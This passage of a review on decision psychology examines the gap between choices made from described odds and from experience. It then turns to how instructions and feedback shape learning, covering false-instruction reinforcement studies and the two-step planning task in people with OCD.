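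*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that people estimate the value of an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes, and that they are more likely to imagine the extreme ones. The model covers decisions from both description and experience, so it can help explain biases in both. But this bias cannot explain why described and experienced choices differ unless experience makes it stronger.

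Memory for extremes also predicts the wrong choice in some problems with rare events. A prize of 32 is extreme, so anyone who has seen it should remember it well and want to gamble. But most of the students who pressed buttons in 2004 refused that gamble. The memory account therefore works best for gambles with common outcomes, like those behind the doors.

### Different weights for the same probability

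Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people who learn from experience underweight rare events relative to their true probabilities, which the participants pressing buttons did not know. Later researchers compared the weights with the frequencies people had actually seen, to test whether a prize seen in 10% of draws influences a choice as much as a stated 10% chance does.

Estimates of how people weight rare events in choices from experience conflict. Wulff and colleagues counted 14 analyses that inferred overweighting, 12 that inferred underweighting, three that found overweighting but less of it than in description, one that found weights close to the frequencies themselves, and two that were inconclusive. Glöckner and colleagues and Markant and colleagues re-analysed the same experiment by Erev and colleagues and drew opposite conclusions. One team estimated γ, the parameter that bends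 the weighting curve, at 0.91, which means slight overweighting of rare events, and the other estimated it at 1.41, which means clear underweighting. The teams used different formulas, and Markant and colleagues modelled the search together with the choice.

The type of problem explains some of the conflict. When Wulff and colleagues fitted a model to the pooled choices, people who learned from experience seemed to weight outcomes roughly by their frequencies if one option was safe. With two risky options, they overweighted rare events, much as people who read descriptions do.

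The card experiment produced overweighting in both formats. For a 5% chance of winning, Cubitt and colleagues estimated a median weight of 0.12 among people who read a description and between 0.06 and 0.10 in the three groups who saw the whole deck. The weight fell below 0.04 only among people whose 18 cards contained too few of the rare colour. Judging by these figures, experience reduces overweighting, and sampling error masks the overweighting that remains.

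Regenwetter and Robinson (2017), in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research*, object to inferring overweighting or underweighting from choices between pairs of gambles. Hertwig and Pleskac, in *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap*, restate the concern that the usual methods can ignore differences between people and variation within one person, and so lead to invalid conclusions about preferences.

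Suppose 60% of a group prefer a sure 3 to a 0.8 chance of 4, and 60% prefer a 0.1 chance of 32 to a sure 3. Both majority choices are consistent with overweighting rare events. Yet as few as 20% of the group may have made both choices, so the combined pattern may not describe most of its members.

Even for one person, the scoring can indicate a bias in weighting probabilities that the person doesn't have. Someone might use true probabilities but have a value function with an exponent of 0.7. For them, the 0.8 chance of 4 is worth 2.11 and the sure 3 is worth 2.16, so they take the 3, and a researcher records overweighting. The 0.1 chance of 32 is worth only 1.13, so they take the 3 again, and the researcher records underweighting.

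Regenwetter and Robinson want researchers to spell out how a preference produces choices, including how the preference varies, before testing for it. In *The construct-behavior gap revisited*, they complain that Hertwig and Pleskac's comment barely addressed this demand. Choices still observably differ between the two formats, but their objection undermines conclusions drawn from that difference about how people weigh probabilities. Estimates for each participant, such as those in the card experiment, are less vulnerable to this objection.

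Oprea and Vieider propose an explanation based on noisy processing of complex problems, which does not require a special attitude to rare events. Noise could produce the readers' choices if, for example, a person who is unsure how to use a stated probability hedges by moving it 30% of the way towards 0.5. A probability of 0.8 becomes 0.71, which makes the chance of 4 worth 2.84, less than the sure 3. A probability of 0.1 becomes 0.22, which makes the chance of 32 worth about 7, more than the sure 3.

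People who learn by pressing buttons can avoid this difficulty by averaging the outcomes from each button and choosing the higher average, without thinking about probabilities. In the pooled data, the median share of described choices that favoured the higher expected value was 55%. After people had sampled every possible outcome, 66% of choices favoured the higher average they had seen. A smaller difference, 69% against 63%, remained in problems where the samples matched the stated probabilities. These results fit an account based on noise, but they also fit others.

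The card experiment limits this explanation. People with a full record of the deck had almost the same weighting curve as people who read percentages, so gradual learning alone did not remove the bias. But the people with the record had learned the frequencies of colours and still had to combine those frequencies with the payoffs, which people who sample the payoffs directly do not have to do.

### Unequal learning rates

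When people receive an outcome after every choice, they may learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, or the reverse. Let α⁺ be the learning rate for outcomes above the current value Q and α⁻ the rate for outcomes below it. For the gamble on 4, Q stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

0.8α⁺(4 − Q) = 0.2α⁻Q

Solving for Q gives

Q = 3.2α⁺ / (0.8α⁺ + 0.2α⁻)

With equal rates, Q settles around 3.2, the expected value. If α⁺ is 0.3 and α⁻ is 0.1, it settles around 3.7. With those rates swapped, it settles around 2.3. Both learners value the sure 3 at 3, so the learner with the higher α⁺ prefers the gamble and the other prefers the sure amount. A small asymmetry is enough to reverse the preference, since the gamble's value falls to exactly 3 when α⁻ is a third larger than α⁺, and below 3 when α⁻ is larger still.

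However, unequal rates do not explain the usual gap. The same calculation values the 0.1 chance of 32 at about 8 for the optimistic learner, who favours good surprises, and at 1.1 for the pessimistic one. The optimistic learner would take both gambles, while the pessimistic one would refuse both. Neither pattern matches the people at the buttons, who mostly took the gamble on 4 and refused the gamble on 32.

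Unequal learning rates also don't explain the choices between doors. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the learner comes to value a door that pays 0 or 40 at 30, and a door that costs 0 or 40 at −10. Each value is 10 points higher than that of the sure alternative, so the learner has the same reason to gamble on gains as on losses. Unequal rates can change how much risk a person takes overall, but to produce opposite effects in different problems, they would have to vary with the problem or combine with another cause.

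### Is the gap an artefact?

Some researchers think the two groups mostly reason alike but have different information. Cubitt and colleagues cite Fox and Hadar (2006) for the claim that sampling error is the only significant cause of the gap. Hadar and Fox later broadened the argument in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*. They found the gap less robust than others had assumed, and attributed it largely to unequal knowledge of which outcomes are possible and which are certain.

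Someone who has drawn seven 3s from a button does not know that it always pays 3. If the other button has paid both 4s and a 0, this person may suspect that the first button can also pay 0, and choose the gamble. A researcher would count this as underweighting the gamble's 0, although the person chose it out of worry about a 0 that the sure option does not contain. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, discuss this possibility and note that studies which listed all possible outcomes found little underweighting, or even found overweighting. This suspicion could also help explain why the gap between described and experienced choices is so much larger when one option is safe.

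Klingebiel and Zhu add the objection that, even when the samples match, a frequency of 20% in a sample gives different information from a stated probability of 20%. In their example, a manager can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one that earns either $12 million or nothing. She has seen five similar launches, one of which succeeded. The new product earns more on average if its chance of success is above 2/12, or 16.7%.

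A manager who reads that the chance is 20% knows that launching has the higher expected value, but a manager with only five observations can't be sure. If she starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a beta distribution for the true rate, with parameters 2 and 5 (successes plus one and failures plus one). The probability that the rate is below 16.7% is then 0.26, so she has some reason to keep the old product even if she doesn't underweight rare successes.

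Klingebiel and Zhu used three groups to separate this uncertainty from the experience of sampling. One group drew samples, another read a record of those samples, and a third read the same frequencies presented as true probabilities. Everyone knew the possible outcomes, and the samplers kept a record on the screen, so forgetting and undiscovered outcomes could not explain differences between the groups. The researchers ran the experiment with 214 students and again with 299 online workers.

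The odds of a choice that fits underweighting were 1.58 times as high for people who drew samples as for people who read probabilities. Reading a record of samples instead of probabilities accounted for 33% of this gap, and drawing the samples instead of reading about them accounted for the rest. The odds were 1.36 times as high for people who drew samples as for people who read the record, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.96 to 1.95, so the experiments do not establish that drawing the samples mattered.

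The fitted weighting curves fell in the same order. The median γ was 0.78 for stated probabilities, 0.94 for sample records and 1.22 for drawn samples. Under the study's weighting formula, these values give a 10% chance weights of about 0.15, 0.11 and 0.06. The confidence intervals overlapped widely, and the estimate for drawn samples implies underweighting, which conflicts with the overweighting in the card experiment.

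Klingebiel and Zhu also modelled individual decisions. People who drew or read samples were more sensitive to the strength of the evidence than people who read probabilities. They were more likely to choose an option when the sample strongly favoured it. In such cases, a choice that looks like underweighting may be good statistical reasoning.

People who learn a choice problem from experience may miss some outcomes, suspect others they haven't seen, and be unsure how well their sample reflects the true odds. These factors make the gap between described and experienced choices an artefact only if the researcher wants to compare how the mind treats learned and stated odds.

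### How much each cause can carry

For choices between a safe and a risky option, the gap is about 20 points. If the 14.8-point gap that remained in the matched-sample experiments is a fair comparison, sampling error accounts for about a quarter of the total. Wulff and colleagues, however, call sampling error the main determinant. Its share depends heavily on the person and the problem. Sampling error can fully explain the choice of someone who never saw the 32, but it can't explain the choice of someone whose sample matched the true odds.

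If uncertainty about what a sample means accounts for a third of the remaining 14.8 points, as in Klingebiel and Zhu's experiments, it would explain another 5 points and leave about 10 for the experience of drawing the outcomes. The true division could be quite different, because this estimate combines studies with different problems and participants, and results from the experiments with matched samples ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points.

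Recency probably explains little of the last 10 points. It does not normally appear when the experimenter ends the search, yet experiments with a fixed, large number of draws still found gaps of about 15 to 23 points. Memory for extremes is a more likely explanation for the reversal with 50/50 gambles, where sampling error has almost no role. Unequal learning rates can shift a person's overall willingness to gamble, but they do not predict the opposite shifts that define the gap.

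Probability weighting can fit whatever difference remains between described and experienced choices, because researchers estimate the weights from the same choices they want to explain. A γ of 1.22 summarises how people chose after sampling, without showing what in their learning or memory made them choose that way.

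## What happens when people receive both instructions and feedback?

Outside the laboratory, people often have both instructions and feedback. A patient might read in a leaflet that a drug gives one person in ten a headache, and then take it every day for a month. In experiments that combine the two, feedback tends to move choices away from the pattern that descriptions alone produce, even when the description is accurate. But a false instruction can keep influencing choices even after dozens of outcomes have contradicted it.

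### Accurate descriptions followed by feedback

Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer (2008), in *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*, had people choose repeatedly between gambles with stated outcomes and probabilities. One group saw the result of each choice and the other did not. The group with feedback gave small probabilities less weight than the group without it. When the researchers fitted a model to each person's choices, they found that feedback moved the weights towards the true probabilities. Feedback therefore seems to have reduced overweighting of small probabilities more than it caused underweighting.

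In *From anomalies to forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017) observed how the same people's choices changed once they received feedback. Participants faced each problem 25 times with its description in view, first five times without feedback and then 20 times with full feedback. At first they chose as if they gave rare events too much weight, as prospect theory predicts. After they saw outcomes, their choices moved towards those that people make from experience.

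This shift is puzzling because someone who believes the stated odds has nothing to learn from the outcomes. A 0.1 chance of winning 32 should produce mostly zeros. Ten draws will all be zeros 35% of the time, so even that result is no reason to doubt the description.

People may update their valuation of an option automatically, whatever they have read about it. With the prospect theory parameters used earlier (an exponent of 0.88 and a γ of 0.65), a 0.1 chance of 32 is worth as much as a sure 4.5, so someone who has only read the description would choose it over a sure 3 in a one-shot test. Suppose Q starts at this 4.5 and each outcome updates it with a learning rate of 0.1. Four zeros in a row would reduce Q to 2.95, and the person would switch to the sure 3. About 66% of such people would draw zeros on their first four choices and switch by their fifth.

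Erev and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on regret. In their model, people partly try to avoid the option that will probably turn out worse, and feedback strengthens this tendency. A person who wants to avoid regret takes a sure 3 over a 0.1 chance of 32, because the 3 turns out better in 90% of rounds. The same person takes a 0.8 chance of 4 over a sure 3, because the gamble turns out better in 80% of rounds. Most people made these choices at the buttons in 2004.

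On either explanation, a one-shot test with stated odds measures how people choose before they have seen any outcomes. That may be what a researcher wants to know about a decision people make once, such as whether to have an operation, but it is a poor guide to how the same people will choose after 20 rounds with visible results. The number of rounds also matters when comparing studies. Garcia and colleagues note that behavioural economists have often asked each person for only one or a few decisions, while brain-imaging studies usually involve hundreds. If participants in an imaging study also see the outcomes, most of the data come from people who have had plenty of feedback, even though every gamble was described to them.

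### When descriptions still matter

Some researchers have concluded that people ignore descriptions once they have experience. In 2011, Lejarraga and Gonzalez compared groups given descriptions, feedback or both. The group given both chose almost exactly like the group given only feedback. Viúdez, Keating and colleagues report in *Instructional control in choice tasks* (2022) that their team had replicated this result, and that adding each option's expected value to the description made no difference.

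They suspected that the choice of problems was responsible. The options in these experiments had similar expected values, so the description did not point to a better one. To test this, they had 47 students in Guadalajara choose 100 times between two buttons in each of two problems. In both problems, one button paid a point with a probability of 0.4. The second button's probability was 0.2 in one problem and 0.8 in the other. Everyone saw what both buttons paid, but only half also saw labels with the odds.

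The students with labels chose the better button more often in both problems, by 0.57 and 0.52 standard deviations, but the evidence is not strong. The p-values of 0.029 and 0.040 came from one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would have given about 0.06 and 0.08.

Sun, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *How descriptions moderate memory biases in experience-based risky choice*, also found that descriptions affect choices. People took more risks with both descriptions and feedback than with feedback alone, particularly with losses. They still over-remembered the best and worst outcomes, but these memories influenced their choices less. Together, these studies suggest that feedback weakens the effect of a description without removing it, and that the effect is easiest to miss when neither option is clearly better.

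### Choosing between a described option and an experienced one

People sometimes choose between an option they have experienced and one that has been described to them, as when a patient compares a familiar drug with a new one. In *Experiential values are underweighted in decisions involving symbolic options* (Garcia, Lebreton and colleagues, 2023), participants learned the value of some options from feedback, then chose between these and options with stated odds. They gave too little weight to the values they had learned from feedback.

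In the extreme case, a person would consider only the described option, taking it if its expected value was positive and refusing it if not. For example, someone who had learned that a symbol paid 80 cents on average would still choose a described gamble with an expected value of 20 cents over it.

Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2024), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, found no such preference for described options. They gave 112 choice problems to students in Konstanz and then to an online sample in the United States, and kept 219 and 248 participants for analysis. One group read descriptions of both options, another sampled both, and a third read about one and sampled the other. To measure a preference for either format in the third group, the researchers added a term β to the rule for choosing the described option:

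P(described) = exp(φV_D + β) / [exp(φV_D + β) + exp(φV_E)]

V_D and V_E are the prospect theory values of the described and experienced options, and φ determines how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. A positive β favours the described option regardless of the options' values. The estimate of β was 0.08 in Konstanz and −0.03 online, and neither differed reliably from zero. With a β of 0.08, people would choose the described option 52% of the time if the two options had equal value.

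This result contradicts the 2023 finding less directly than it seems to. Someone who looked only at the described option would take it when it offered a gain and refuse it when it offered a loss. Across problems with both gains and losses, this person might choose the described option about half the time, so β could be close to zero. Better evidence against neglect comes from how people searched. In Konstanz, participants drew a median of 19 outcomes from an experienced option when the other was described, compared with 13 per option when they had to sample both. People who intended to ignore the experienced option would have had little reason to sample it more. Online, the medians were 15 and 10, but that difference was not statistically significant.

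The two research teams also gave people different kinds of experience. Participants in the 2023 study learned from feedback before they saw the described option, so they had to recall a value and compare it with odds on the screen. Participants in the Konstanz study could sample while the description was in view and stop when they felt ready. This let them look for the information they needed, such as whether the sampled option paid more often than the stated 30%. Learning from earlier choices may also teach people which of two symbols is better without giving them a clear idea of what either is worth. An experiment that varied the timing and the type of feedback separately could test these explanations.

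Tiede and colleagues suggest that people convert both options into a common form to compare them. In studies they cite, where people priced options one at a time, description and experience did lead to different valuations. Their estimates of γ, the parameter that controls the curvature of the weighting function, give the idea some support. A lower γ means people give rare outcomes more weight relative to the frequencies they saw.

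| Sample | Both described | Both experienced | Mixed: described option | Mixed: experienced option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konstanz | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Online | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The difference between description and experience in the two samples was 0.19 and 0.16 when both options had the same format, but only about 0.07 and 0.08 in the mixed group. A model with one set of parameters for both options also fitted the mixed choices better than a model with two. But the small differences in the mixed group were in the same direction in both samples, and in Konstanz the 95% interval only just included zero, so the data are compatible with a difference about half the usual size.

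The choice of problems may also have helped hide a gap, because about 90% of them had two risky options, and earlier studies had found little or no gap in such problems. Participants also sampled a lot, which may have made the gap smaller. In a simulation by Tiede and colleagues, the gap in mixed choices was 4.9 percentage points after five draws from an option and 1.5 points after 20. In an earlier experiment, published in 2014, Ert and Trautmann did find a gap in mixed choices. They offered people a described gamble and an experienced one with the same odds, and the higher the chance of winning, the more people preferred the experienced gamble. People would choose this way if they overweight a rare win when they read about it or underweight it when they sample it.

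### Rules and contingencies

The psychologist B. F. Skinner distinguished between contingency-shaped behaviour, which develops through its consequences, and rule-governed behaviour, which follows a verbal statement of what to do or what will happen. Martínez Sánchez, Herrera Aragón and Pérez Fernández (2025) write in *Instructional Control* that humans differ from other species in that verbal descriptions can control their behaviour.

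The two kinds of behaviour can look identical. Suppose a machine pays people for pressing a button slowly. One person has learned this by trial and error, and another has read a sign that says "press slowly". If the machine starts to reward fast pressing instead, the person who experiments will probably notice, but the person who follows the sign may never press fast enough to find out.

Psychologists studied this difference with reinforcement schedules, which are rules for when a response, such as a lever press, earns a reward. A variable-ratio schedule rewards a press after an unpredictable number of presses, so pressing faster earns more. A variable-interval schedule rewards the first press after an unpredictable delay, so pressing faster earns almost nothing extra. Animals respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules.

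In *Uninstructed human responding*, Matthews, Shimoff and colleagues (1977) tested whether people do the same. Students worked in pairs, in separate rooms, for points they could exchange for money. One student pressed a telegraph key on a variable-ratio schedule. The other was on a variable-interval schedule that made rewards available at the same intervals at which the first student had earned them. The experimenters did not mention the key in their instructions, but taught students to press it by shaping, rewarding actions that came closer and closer to a key press.

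Like animals, these students pressed faster on the ratio schedule. When the experimenters swapped the schedules, some pairs reversed their rates within a single session. The difference in rates did not appear reliably in pairs who had watched an experimenter demonstrate the key press. But it was also unreliable among students who received their points automatically, without having to press a second button to collect them. Instruction was therefore not the only reason people failed to respond to the schedule.

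Galizio (1979), in *Contingency-shaped and rule-governed behavior*, asked when people stop following an instruction. His participants worked on several schedules on which they could avoid losing money by responding. With accurate instructions, they adjusted their responses to each schedule. When Galizio made the instructions inaccurate, participants kept following them if they lost no money by doing so, and stopped if they did. He concluded that following instructions is itself a behaviour that depends on its consequences.

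The result also shows why people may keep following an outdated instruction. If they believe they must respond every ten seconds to avoid a loss, and the experimenter removes the losses, they will respond and lose nothing, as they expected. Only someone who disobeyed the instruction would discover that responding was no longer necessary.

In *Instructional versus schedule control of humans' choices in situations of diminishing returns* (Hackenberg and Joker, 1994), four adults chose between a source that gave a point after a fixed wait and one whose wait grew longer each time they used it. Choosing the fixed source reset the growing wait to zero. The instructions gave a sequence of choices that was the best one at first. The researchers then gradually changed how fast the wait grew but left the instructions as they were. All four participants kept to the old sequence for some time after it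 had stopped being the best one. Eventually their choices became more varied, and they moved towards sequences that suited the new waits.

A true instruction can also omit useful information. Viúdez and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Takahashi and Shimakura in which 15 people divided their responses between two levers on variable-interval schedules. The researchers told one group only that the number of presses did not matter, told another how often each lever would produce a reward, and told a third both. People told how often each lever would produce a reward matched their pressing more closely to the rewards than people told only that the number of presses did not matter.

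People did not follow false labels for long when the feedback was clear. In a second experiment, Viúdez and colleagues told five students that two buttons would be rewarded equally often, although one was rewarded three times as often as the other. The students pressed the better button about twice as often as the other. When the same labels were true, they had pressed both about equally. The reported p-value of 0.004 overstates the evidence because the analysis treated 30 sessions from five people as independent. The direction of the result does fit Galizio's account, since these students could learn how often each button was rewarded by trying both, and switching carried little penalty.

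### False instructions in reward learning

In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) used a task where people learn which symbols are most likely to earn a reward. They falsely told participants that a particular symbol had the highest or the lowest chance of reward. Participants kept choosing according to the instruction even though the outcomes contradicted it.

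Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and analysed data from 103 people. Participants learned by choosing between the symbols in three pairs (A and B, C and D, E and F), with feedback, 80 times per pair. In each pair, the first symbol was more likely to earn a reward. D and F earned rewards equally often, but the instructions said that D had the best chance of being correct.

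A typical participant chose the better symbol about 66% of the time in the E–F pair, which had no false instruction, and 43% of the time in the C–D pair, which had one. The second figure is worse than guessing. Participants learned from the feedback, and their choices in the C–D pair improved from block to block. But in a later test without feedback, the odds of their choosing D over F were almost five to one.

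There are two main explanations. In the first, the instruction biases learning. The person gives extra weight to outcomes that agree with it and less weight to outcomes that don't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. If a reward counts as 1 and no reward as 0, the learning rule for D becomes:

Q_D ← Q_D + kα(1 − Q_D) after a reward

Q_D ← Q_D + (α/k)(0 − Q_D) after no reward

The factor k is at least 1 and measures the strength of the bias. Tardiff and colleagues allowed separate factors for rewards and non-rewards. Suppose D pays off 30% of the time and C 70% of the time. With α = 0.2 and k = 3, the learned value of D settles around 0.79 and that of C around 0.7, so the person has actually learned to value the worse symbol more, and prefers it.

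In the second explanation, the person learns correctly, but the instruction biases the choice. D's value settles around 0.3, as it should. When the person chooses, however, the instruction adds a bonus b to it:

P(D) = exp((Q_D + b)/τ) / [exp((Q_D + b)/τ) + exp(Q_C/τ)]

The parameter τ sets how random the choices are. With b = 0.5, the person treats D as if it were worth 0.8 and again prefers it to C.

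A bias in learning and a bias in choice lead to nearly the same choices, so researchers have to infer the mechanism from small differences in how well each model fits. Doll and colleagues found that a model with biased learning fitted best. They suggested that the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, which hold the instruction, distort what the striatum learns from reward. Tardiff and colleagues found that a model with biased choice fitted best.

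The disagreement may come from the models the two studies compared. The earlier choice-bias model compared D with an even chance of reward rather than with the other symbol on the screen, and its bias shrank as people became more certain about D. Tardiff and colleagues used the fixed bonus b instead, which Doll and colleagues had not tested. The later study therefore tested a stronger version of the choice-bias explanation, although a different learning-bias model might still do better.

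Brain imaging suggests that instructions affect some learning systems more than others. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* (2016), people learned which signals predicted an unpleasant outcome. Among those who received instructions, activity in the striatum and part of the frontal cortex changed with the instructions, while activity in the amygdala changed with the feedback. One system could therefore record the outcomes accurately while another distorts them. However, learning about rewards may work differently.

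What a test measures depends on whether the instruction biases learning or only choice. If it biases learning, the person's learned values are wrong, and the error should persist for a while after the experimenter admits that the instruction was false. A learning rate estimated from the choices would then partly measure how much the person trusted the experimenter. If the instruction biases only choice, the person's choices don't accurately reflect what they have learned. They should switch to C as soon as they learn that the advice was false, and if asked, they could report fairly accurately how often each symbol was rewarded. The preference for D over F in the later test doesn't show which mechanism is responsible, because nobody had withdrawn the instruction.

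In two studies, differences in scores may have more to do with following instructions than with learning from rewards. Tardiff and colleagues found that people with two copies of a gene variant linked to better working memory did worse on the C–D pair. This finding is tentative because the group had only 15 participants and the study only partly replicated an earlier genetic result. *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* (2022) describes an earlier comparison of 48 patients with 38 healthy people. The patients performed better on the task because the false instruction affected them less. A psychologist who took the scores as a measure of learning ability would have concluded that the patients were better learners.

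Accurate instructions create the same problem, but it is harder to see. If D is the best symbol and the experimenter says so, someone who obeys and learns nothing from the outcomes will get the same score as someone who learned this from the rewards. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change which symbol is best without announcing it, and see who switches.

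## Do instructions change the strategy that a learning task reveals?

Experimenters can tell people what to choose, as they did with the false advice about symbol D, or explain how a task works and leave the choice to the participant. They usually give this explanation before the two-step task, which psychologists use to test whether people plan ahead or repeat whatever choices were rewarded. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) left the explanation out at first. Most of their healthy volunteers showed no sign of planning after 900 trials, but about half of those who then heard how the task worked began to plan.

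### How the two-step task works

Model-free learning means repeating actions that earned a reward, without considering why they earned it. The rule for updating Q after each outcome is an example. Model-based learning means choosing an action by predicting where it leads. The "model" is the learner's knowledge of the task, such as which button leads to which screen. Model-based learning takes more computation than model-free learning, but it makes better use of each outcome and adapts faster when conditions change. Many researchers identify model-free learning with habit and model-based learning with goal-directed action.

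Daw and colleagues introduced the best-known version of the task in 2011. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues used a simpler one, with four circles on a screen. The participant presses the up or down arrow key to choose between two circles in the middle. Then a circle on the left or right lights up. The participant presses the matching arrow key and receives either a coin or nothing.

For half of the participants, the up key lit the left circle 80% of the time and the right circle 20%, while the down key did the reverse. The other half had the opposite arrangement. The 80% event is a common transition and the 20% event is a rare one. One side circle gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. The better side stayed the same for long stretches but sometimes switched, so participants had to keep learning.

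Suppose both side circles and both first choices have a learned value of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. The participant presses up, and the right circle lights up, which is rare after that key. The circle pays a coin worth 1. The simplest model-free learner credits the coin to the up key. The value of up rises to 0.75 while down stays at 0.5, so the learner presses up again.

A model-based learner credits the right circle instead, so the value of that circle rises to 0.75. The learner then works out what each key is worth from where it usually leads:

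Q(up) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55

Q(down) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70

This learner switches to down, because down is the more reliable way to reach the right circle. The two kinds of learner disagree only after rare transitions:

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | Repeats first choice | Repeats first choice |
| Common transition, no coin | Switches | Switches |
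| Rare transition, coin | Repeats first choice | Switches |
| Rare transition, no coin | Switches | Repeats first choice |

Researchers calculate how often a person repeats the first choice after each kind of trial. If a coin makes repetition more likely regardless of the transition, they infer model-free learning. If the coin's effect depends on the transition (a statistical interaction), they infer model-based learning. They also fit a mixture of the two kinds of learning to each person's choices and estimate the weight of each.

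*Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* describes the standard version, in which participants also choose between two options at the second step, and each option's chance of reward drifts slowly. In *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) say that researchers widely regard the task as a gold standard for measuring the two kinds of learning. Psychiatric researchers use it to look for planning deficits. For example, *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* draws on five samples of people who did some version of it.

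One of the main findings concerns obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have recurring unwanted thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain acts. Earlier studies with the standard task found less model-based choice in people with OCD and in healthy volunteers who reported similar symptoms. This seems to fit the disorder, since a compulsion looks like an action that continues regardless of its results. But participants in these studies normally receive detailed instructions, so a low score could mean that someone plans poorly or that they did not understand the instructions.

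### What people learn without an explanation

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues at first told participants only that the arrow keys controlled the screen, that a coin meant money, and that they should gain as many rewards as possible. Participants completed four sessions of 300 trials in one day. Some received an explanation of the task between the third and fourth sessions.

In the first session, the 67 healthy volunteers chose like model-free learners. A coin made them more likely to repeat their first choice (a regression coefficient of 1.17), and this effect appeared from the start. The interaction between coin and transition (0.10) was indistinguishable from zero.

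The volunteers had nevertheless learned something about the structure. They pressed the key for the side circle after 399 milliseconds when the transition was common and after 514 milliseconds when it was rare, so they were probably preparing for the more likely circle. They did not yet use this knowledge to choose between up and down. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, report a similar gap between knowledge and choice.

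By the third session, the interaction had grown by 0.39, and people with a larger interaction earned more coins. But the change was uneven. When the researchers fitted each person's choices separately, adding model-based learning to a model-free rule significantly improved the fit for only 10 of the 67. At a threshold of 0.05, about three purely model-free people could pass this test by chance, so 10 may be a slight overestimate.

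Rushing does not explain the result. The researchers ran a slower version with 20 new volunteers, who had to wait one second before each key press. After three sessions of 150 trials, only three of the volunteers passed the test for model-based learning.

Even the short instructions may have discouraged people from learning the structure. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that asking people to gain as many rewards as possible drew their attention to the coins and away from the links between keys and circles. In an earlier experiment that they cite, people watched the transitions without any rewards, learned the structure, and later used it to earn rewards.

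### What the explanation changed

The explanation covered the links between keys and circles and the way the rewards changed. To measure its effect, the researchers excluded the 10 volunteers who already seemed to plan. Of the other 57 volunteers, 41 heard the explanation and 16 did not. In the fourth session, 21 of the 41 who heard it passed the test for model-based learning, compared with one of the 16 who did not.

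The groups were not perfectly matched. Everyone in New York heard the explanation, so the group that did not hear it came entirely from Lisbon. Seven of the 23 people in that group had already passed the test by session 3, compared with three of the 44 in the other group. The researchers removed these 10, which may have left slower learners in the group without an explanation. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 51% and 6%, and the average weight on model-based values also rose much more in the group that heard the explanation.

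Even after the explanation, 20 of the 41 failed the test. Some may have misunderstood the explanation or found planning too much trouble. Others may have planned a little, but too inconsistently for the test to detect in 300 trials.

The explanation also changed parts of the model that have nothing to do with planning. In the mixture that the researchers fitted, the model-free rule for the first choice was

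Q(key) ← (1 − α)Q(key) + α[λr + (1 − λ)Q(circle)]

Here r is 1 for a coin and 0 for nothing, and λ (unrelated to loss aversion here) sets how much the value of the key depends on the coin rather than on the value of the side circle. When λ is 1, only the coin counts, as in the example above. When λ is lower, the value of the side circle counts too. After the explanation, λ fell by 0.23. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that people who know that the coin depends on the side circle treat the two circles as more distinct, so each can acquire its own value.

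People who heard the explanation also became more likely to repeat their last choice regardless of the result. They had learned that the better side changed only occasionally, so a single miss was a poor reason to switch. A researcher who knew only the fitted parameters might have mistaken this strategy for stubbornness.

### A deficit that depends on the teaching

The study also included 46 people with OCD and 49 with other mood and anxiety disorders. All of them heard the explanation after the third session.

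Experience helped the OCD group less than it helped the healthy volunteers. Between the first and third sessions, the interaction that indicates model-based learning rose by 0.39 in the healthy volunteers but changed by −0.04 in the OCD group, a statistically significant difference. It rose by 0.20 in the group with other disorders, which did not differ reliably from the healthy volunteers.

The evidence for this deficit comes mainly from the regression. In the fitted mixture, the weight on model-based values did not rise reliably even in healthy volunteers. The proportion of individuals who passed the test for planners by session 3 also differed little between the groups, at 11% of the people with OCD (5 of 46) and 15% of the healthy volunteers.

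After the explanation, the two groups improved by similar amounts. Among people who had not passed the test by session 3, the interaction rose by 0.88 in the OCD group and 1.07 in the healthy group. The weight on model-based values rose by 1.22 and 1.17, respectively. The researchers would have reported a planning deficit in OCD if they had tested only the effect of experience, but not if they had tested only the effect of the explanation.

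The count of new planners is less conclusive. After the explanation, 15 of 41 people with OCD passed the test (37%), compared with 21 of 41 healthy volunteers (51%) and 25 of 37 people with other disorders (68%). The 15-point difference between the OCD and healthy groups could easily be due to chance, but with groups of this size, the true difference could also be more than 30 points. So although the study found no deficit after the explanation, it doesn't rule one out.

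Instructions also cannot fully explain why results on OCD differ, because people with OCD did worse on the standard task despite receiving instructions. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues point to other differences. Their task has no choice at the second step, which puts less strain on working memory, and its circles stay in the same place. Their participants had also practised for 900 trials before they heard the explanation, which may have made it easier to understand. No group heard it at the start, so the study cannot show whether the explanation would have had the same effect without long practice.

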